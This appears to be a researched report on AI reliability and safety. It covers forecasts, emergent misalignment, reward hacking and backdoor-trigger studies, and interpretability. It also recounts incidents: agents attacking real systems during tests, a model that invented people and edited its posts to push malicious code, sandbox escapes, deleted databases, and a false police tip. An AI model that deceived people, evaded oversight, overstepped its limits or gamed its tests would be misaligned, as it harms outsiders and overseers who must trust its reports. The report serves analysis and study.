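People can forecast the trend with some success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a forecast made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. After a new model reached about 12 hours, the forecaster decided the guess was too low. METR's November figure is well within the range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

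Measuring time horizons is becoming harder, partly because of the cost. To time two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work, and models might well outgrow the tasks within a year. Much important work also has no answer that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The newest models came close to the standard, which models a year earlier had clearly missed. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that the recent acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

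Horizons also look much shorter in data from inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' figures are probably the better guide to messy work in a hospital or a bank. But a gap that large makes forecasting harder, because experts can disagree by a factor of 30 about how long a model can work on its own even when they know which model they are discussing.

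### The gap between best and worst performance

Time horizons and most benchmarks measure what a model can do, but safety depends more on how often it fails at things it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, measured both by testing 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model got credit for a group only if it answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

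This is the p-to-the-power-k calculation again, with k equal to 16. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right about 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is higher because each model's errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of four variants, though the models almost always solved the other three. Human reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic and had clear answers.

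People's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where models fail. Models did worst on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest tasks, and they almost always solved the logic problems that people found hardest. A supervisor who checks only the cases that seem difficult may therefore miss the model's mistakes.

Reliability also depends on settings that the customer controls. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did less reasoning before it answered, its consistent success on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 98 to 55 per cent. A company that tested the model and then reduced its reasoning to save money could no longer rely on the test results.

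The exam makes models look worse than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 91 per cent of the main questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on a single try. Nobody tested the volunteers for consistency.

More testing helps, but it can't rule out rare failures. If a developer runs n tests and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the model might still fail once in 1,000 tasks, or 1,000 times a day if customers give it a million tasks a day. This limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the later work, which they weren't in the certificate story.

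### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change a model's behaviour in areas that have no obvious connection to the training. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

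In one variation of the experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. That model behaved normally on other requests, so the harmful behavior depended on the apparent deceit and not on the insecure code alone. In a second variation, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. That model gave harmful answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have judged it safe.

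Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate a long list of possible results by how surprising each would be. These researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

Other groups soon found the same effect with other kinds of training. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports in place of code. They got harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. Later in 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming exercises during training, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 per cent of the time. The researchers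 had first given the model documents that described the cheats, so the result was not entirely accidental.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The first is that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can imitate many kinds of character, and further training on examples of hidden sabotage pushes it towards a malicious one. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model give harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) adds some support with its finding that further training tends to reuse functions the model already had.

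The second explanation is that general bad behaviour is easier to learn than bad behaviour limited to one subject. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to give bad advice generally, because that fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model. The two explanations are compatible, since a change of character may well be the smaller change.

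Few companies would train a model on deliberate sabotage, and the effects can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples. The more realistic danger is that a company adapts a model with its own records, some of which contain careless or dishonest work, and then tests the model only on the job it was bought for. Nobody knows how often that causes harm.

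### Can researchers look inside?

If testing from outside can't cover every situation, developers might instead examine how a model works internally, which researchers call interpretability. One approach is to study neurons, the small units inside a network that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. For years most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

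In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, was apparently responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. Two studies in November supported this view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping only the most active 8 per cent of the neurons tested in one model raised the loss by just 2.9 per cent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

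Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Size is also a problem. The blogger inneratom-ai tested 23 open models for *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word but many more neurons in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

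Even a correct description of every neuron would not let developers predict what a model will do. As Perrow argued about chemical plants, engineers can understand each part and still be surprised by how the parts behave together. The practical results so far are useful but modest. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in retrained models, but usually detected harmful text less well than purpose-built classifiers. They also tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and most seemed only to hide it.

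An easier way to check models is to read the reasoning that many of them write out before answering and look for signs of trouble, but this is becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team has largely moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

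### Does training for good behaviour carry over?

Developers would not need to foresee every situation if a model trained to behave well in some situations also behaved well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging results from training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the test was very different from the training. Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised scores on it but did not improve the models' results in separate audits, so a model can apparently learn to pass a safety test without becoming much safer.

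Seven months later Lindsey judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with what Kutasov and colleagues showed, which was that some training carries over, because Lindsey was describing what often happens. The work on emergent misalignment found that six thousand examples of bad code can affect a model's behaviour on almost any subject, yet careful training in good behaviour may affect it on only a few. So far developers mostly have to train a model to find out how widely the training will change its behaviour.

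Not understanding a model does not in itself make the model dangerous. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane and colleagues worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Giving it was mostly the right decision, because long experience had shown what it did. Even with that experience, researchers did not link aspirin until around 1980 to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. But aspirin stayed the same throughout those decades, so each year of use added to what doctors knew about it, whereas companies often replace a frontier model within months. A hospital may therefore have better reason to trust a simple program that has read the same kind of scan for five years than a far more capable model released last month, even if nobody fully understands either.

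## What harm have AI agents done by mistake?

AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, deleted business records and posted private images on public websites while carrying out tasks people had given them. The known damage is small compared with any catastrophe. In the best-documented cases, no one was physically harmed, and the owners of two deleted databases got their data back.

### Tests that reached real systems

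In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside firm had built. Each test gave the model a fictional story and required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the real internet.

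| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
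| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders | Concluded at first that it was in a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it found otherwise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, attributed incidents like these to "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Anthropic similarly described the first three incidents in July as closer to operational failures.

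Anthropic changed its mind after its researchers re-ran the models from various points in each incident and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that the network was real grew clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same signs one at a time and without the history, were far more likely to treat them as evidence of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found what it calls recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Opus 4.7 responded better to correction, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

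So two faults had to coincide, much as several did in Microsoft's outage. Anthropic believes a properly isolated network would have prevented all four incidents. A model that stopped when the evidence no longer fitted the story would probably have prevented most of them too.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what a model did. That search missed some tests, including the one in which the fourth incident occurred in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed more closely. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

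These numbers don't give a rate of harm. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the second search. The first search had already found six of those runs, or one in 23,500 of the transcripts it covered. The proportions differ by a factor of about 3,000 because the second search included a huge amount of unrelated work, and an initial scan set aside 98 per cent of it. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs in which a model could have done damage, which is unknown. It would also require records of customers' everyday use, and this search mostly covered testing and training.

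On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site's records show the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

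Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups wrongly submitted forms with cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or got around a restriction, and describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The false tip seems different, because the task was to do something with a page that had a form on it, and nobody had ruled out submitting it.

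### Deleted databases, and agents that make repairs

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build apps by describing them. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly wrote that the deletion was irreversible, and Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones.

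A similar accident in April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in about nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and the hosting company, Railway, kept the backups in the same place. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

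People make this mistake too. In 2017 a tired engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted a live database while trying to fix a fault. The company permanently lost about six hours of data because its backups had not been working. Nobody has good figures on whether agents do this more or less often than engineers doing the same work.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, expects agents to cause a new kind of incident. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to a proposal by the developer Boris Tane to have agents handle the alerts when a company's software breaks, repair what they can, and call a person only for something new. Hochstein accepts that this will often work, because a controller has to be complex to deal with many kinds of trouble, and agents are complex enough. But that complexity also makes their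 behaviour hard to predict, and they can't make repairs unless someone lets them act without asking.

Hochstein worries about what agents will do when they meet a problem they can't solve. They might keep trying without calling anyone, and make things worse each time. Engineers would then have to deal with a fault that was already too hard for the agents, plus everything the agents had done to it, and might have to fight agents that were still making changes. Microsoft's engineers struggled to understand their outage even though fairly simple software had produced the automatic response to it.

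The engineers would also be out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to take over the easy work and leave people with the hardest cases, which they then have less experience handling.

This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't cite a case that followed the whole course, but the two deletions contain parts of it. An attempted repair deleted PocketOS's data, and Replit's agent gave wrong information about how to recover. Tane's plan depends on agents stopping when they should, which Anthropic found its models did badly. Newer models seem to be better at it. In one set of simulated coding jobs, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely) in 59 per cent of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 never did.

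### Why can a team of agents be less careful than one?

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, and some of the worst behaviour so far has come from groups of agents. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had been sharing tools and assignments for weeks on a message board they had made inside OpenAI's systems. After OpenAI deleted the board, the agents made another, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one agent that cited its peers' actions in its written reasoning as a reason to continue the attack.

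Groups of agents can also go wrong in less obvious ways. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that teams could be better at the work but less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tried to explain why.

In their main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers had made sure that no program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so a program that met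 the cost target would miss at least half the cases.

Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

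In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a company can't tell from one task how much less careful a team will be on another, even with the same model.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. To test this, they had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. All three were less common in teams. The agents tended to stick to their own parts of the job, which is often what a customer wants.

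The table shows the estimated improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models. The last column shows the improvement that remains after allowing for the three behaviours. A low figure there suggests that better checking explains most of the improvement.

| Arrangement | Improvement | Improvement not explained by checking |
|---|---|---|
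| One agent working alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for dangers to patients. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The written specification worked differently from the lead. It seems to have made each coder more cautious, but it didn't lead to more checking.

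The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it towards finding lapses in the bad runs, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. All the models were Claude models. Since the two targets conflicted, a program that missed more sepsis cases usually came closer to the cost target. A hospital might conceivably choose that trade-off, but in many of the team runs no agent seems to have identified it.

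### Was the British test an accident?

The hardest case to classify comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To find the limits of what the models could do, AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the test, including some against real people. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

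In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. The people running the tests had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and were not watching the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions also gave the agent the false impression that it could succeed only by going outside the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, attributes more of the problem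 to the models, since several developers have had the same trouble despite very large financial incentives to eliminate it.

Later experiments gave Hobbhahn's side more support. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. In the original test, too, some agents had gone out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI (2026) now counts alignment failures among the causes.

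Nobody at AISI meant to harm the maintainer, so this was an accident in the broad sense, or a near miss, since the attack failed. "Accident" doesn't describe the agent's own conduct well, because the agent invented people in order to finish the exercise AISI had set. But AISI doesn't report any attempt to gain power. The incident seems to have been both an accident and a case of misalignment.

The disagreement matters because the two causes have different remedies. Testers can deal with a bad set-up by closing off the network, but if the tendency is in the models, that does little for a business whose agents need the internet. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but it can't yet say how likely such activity is.

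### What do many near misses tell us about a disaster?

These cases are a small part of what the companies are now investigating. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents. An incident is loosely defined as any case in which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not it succeeded. The count includes some tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

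Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and Mills gives no number for those that did. OpenAI has disclosed some of them. Its agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they also caused a shutdown earlier in the year at RubyGems, a service where programmers share code.

A large number of incidents partly reflects a large amount of testing. In one set of tests, all impossible to solve from inside the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents even if nothing went wrong in the outside world.

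The 3/n rule for clean tests applies here too. If 30,000 incidents have caused no catastrophe, the next 30,000 could still cause up to three under the rule, assuming the incidents are independent and typical of future ones. They aren't independent, since four of the seven runs in Anthropic's assessment attacked the same company and most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Many also happened in tests, where an agent had no power station or hospital to damage.

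Safety engineers have argued about this kind of inference for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many firms concluded that cutting small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. On 20 April 2010 managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, partly to mark seven years without a serious injury to its workers. That evening the rig exploded and killed 11 people. Its good record on falls and crushed fingers was a poor guide to the condition of the well. If a few events also cause most of the losses from AI, an average over small incidents could be just as misleading.

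We can learn more from a near miss if a disaster would begin in the same way. The false tip has little in common with a blackout, but an agent that deletes live data to fix a login problem is a much closer match, because agents could have the same kind of permission over a hospital's records or a grid's control software. It then matters what stopped the damage. A spam filter stopped the false tip, a suspicious maintainer stopped the attack in the British test, and Railway was able to recover PocketOS's data. AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and a maintainer who has to read a hundred convincing submissions a day may be less careful.

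Near misses can also make a disaster less likely if people find out about them and act. The record on this is mixed. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after its September incidents, and newer Claude models do better on tests modelled on Anthropic's own incidents. But Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the industry still has no standard way to report such failures, so a hospital about to give an agent control of its records may never hear how a similar agent went wrong elsewhere.

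## Which harms from AI came as a surprise, and could they have been foreseen?

Some harms from AI have surprised the companies and officials responsible, but someone else had usually described the danger already. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Researchers had first measured that tendency in language models more than two years earlier. In November 2026 a run of outages hit American banks, airlines and government networks, and some officials blamed the rush to repair software flaws that AI had found. That explanation is plausible for the bank outages, unproven for most of the others, and almost certainly wrong for the most serious one.

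### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email failed on Thursday 12 November. The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. The following Monday, some JPMorgan Chase customers could not use the bank's services, and United Airlines briefly delayed its flights. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Apple Pay also had outages within a few days. So did the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, on its network for classified information.

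The proposed explanation begins with AI models that can now find security flaws in software quickly and cheaply. Attackers have similar models, so leaving a flaw open is more dangerous than before. Banks and agencies therefore hurry to install fixes, called patches, often without fully testing them. Some patches then break older systems that rely on the software they change, even without an attack.

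Software fixes have certainly become much more common. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

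Suppose, using invented figures, that one fix in 500 breaks something important. A bank that installs 60 fixes a month would have one breakage about every eight months. With 1,200 fixes a month, it would have more than two a month, even if its engineers were as careful as before. The number of changes that could go wrong rises twentyfold, although the number of installations doesn't, because Microsoft ships its fixes in bundles.

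### Did the fixes cause the outages?

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said on 17 November that the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems as the cause of the outages, but he called this preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that his statement named no affected systems and established no common cause. A spokesperson for his team told Forlini that botched fixes were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages".

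*The Washington Sun* reported much the same, citing three anonymous sources. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), the sources said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. This may not be independent evidence, because Warner's staff and the newspaper's sources could have relied on the same few briefings.

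| Date | What failed | What the operator blamed | Evidence for a rushed security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email | A dormant fault in a July update | None in Microsoft's account |
| 13 November | The FAA's network | A new router | None, and a good deal against |
| 16 November | Chase's banking services | An internal software bug | Warner's office, anonymous sources, some bankers |
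| By 17 November | The NSA's classified network | Scheduled routine maintenance | Warner's office, anonymous sources |

The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the newspaper's claim misleading. Its article *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) says the official explanations contradict the claim and calls the broader idea of a new systemic risk unproven. "Unproven" is fair, but "contradict" is too strong for Chase and the NSA. A bad security fix is a software bug, and engineers often install fixes during scheduled maintenance, so neither explanation rules out a bad fix. The Straits Times' report adds some support in the case of the banks, because banking executives told reporters they were rushing to deal with patches after an outage that week.

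Some coverage claimed far more than this. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relied on the same anonymous sources, and neither the banks nor the NSA had publicly admitted this. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related.

The timing of the outages is weak evidence that AI caused them. Downdetector, a service that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a usual five. A few unusually large outages would explain both the high number of complaints and the low number of outages. If major outages arrived at random at the usual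 rate, about one week in nine would have three or more. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes John Herrman of *New York* magazine, who called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence" but also expects outages to become routine.

If rushed fixes did bring down the banks, the harm was structural, because the models that found the flaws worked as intended and each bank had good reason to hurry.

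### What stopped the flights?

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data to controllers and links them by radio to aircraft. At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November, a flood of data began to destabilise it, with 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop* (2026). Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports. The FAA stopped departures nationwide while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that controllers never lost radar or radio completely, but at least 827 flights had to divert. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) puts the number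 of delayed flights at more than 10,000.

Many people suspected SMART, an AI tool the FAA had recently introduced to advise controllers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART only makes recommendations and is not connected to the main air traffic control systems. Duffy had an interest in clearing it, but everything investigators have found since supports his account.

The official explanation kept changing in other respects:

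- On the evening of the stop, officials blamed ageing equipment and said that newly installed digital equipment had kept working.
- Within days the FAA had traced the flood to two possible sources, in Texas and Arkansas. The contractor that runs the network, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site.
- On 30 November L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made worse.
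- On 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, blamed a "bad installation". He said that a fault in the fibre line had kept the router from configuring itself, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).
- On 2 December Duffy told senators that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and had not monitored the network properly. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate, as reported in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). One question is whether the company misrepresented its testing.

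The later accounts differ on who or what was at fault. "Incompatibility" suggests the equipment, while "bad installation" suggests L3Harris, which says it welcomes the investigation. Duffy also conceded that the FAA should have supervised the company better. In all of these accounts the trouble involved a new router, and none of them mentions AI or an urgent security fix.

Bedford told Congress he was surprised that one device at a remote site could set off such a flood, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). Something very similar had happened in November 2009, when a router failed in Salt Lake City on the same FAA programme, under the company then called Harris, and brought down other FAA systems, according to Route Fifty's *FAA IT glitch puts shadow on Harris contract* (2009). The outage started eight minutes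 after engineers began replacing a router at 5 a.m., and they needed about three hours to find the cause. eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* explains that alarms for overloaded processors had not alerted anyone and that the routers the engineers sampled looked normal.

A more recent warning came in September 2025, when a telecommunications failure disrupted flights at both of Dallas's main airports and the FAA criticised L3Harris's oversight, according to Aviation Week's *Cut Cables Trigger Dallas Flight Disruptions*. In May 2026 L3Harris (2026) announced that it had finished half of the upgrade and called this proof that such work could be done at "unprecedented speed" without disrupting flights. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) notes that it had finished more than 70 per cent by the time of the ground stop.

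### Will the flood of fixes pass?

David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations are pushing complex systems to run faster and more cheaply while cutting out tests and safeguards. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb thinks the November outages had very little in common. In her view, they were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known for decades, and had nothing to do with using AI to write or ship code.

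These views can be reconciled, since Fong-Jones describes how a failure spreads and Woods describes why there may be less to stop it. The 2009 outage supports Fong-Jones because it closely resembled the 2026 one and happened long before AI could have played any part. If the inspector general finds that L3Harris neglected testing, that will support what Woods says about missing safeguards, but not about any role for AI. It would help most to know how often security fixes caused outages before and after AI began finding so many flaws, but neither of them gives that figure.

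Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test updates fully. But he expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as companies repair their old software. He compares the disruption to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is much better than letting the bridge collapse.

Whether he is right depends mostly on how quickly new code adds flaws. Suppose, again with invented figures, that existing software contains 10,000 serious flaws, that AI finds a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, and that new code adds 100 a month. Engineers would have 1,000 flaws to fix in the first month and about 350 a month a year later, falling towards 100. If new code added 500 flaws a month, the number to fix would never fall below 500 a month. AI is also speeding up the writing of code, and a better model may find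 flaws that earlier ones missed, so the number to fix could peak several times.

Companies could also rush out fixes for fewer flaws. Of the 100,000 flaws that researchers had publicly disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because not every attack comes to light. Engineers also have to guess which flaws attackers will use, and a bank that guesses wrong may lose its customers' money.

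### The update that flattered users

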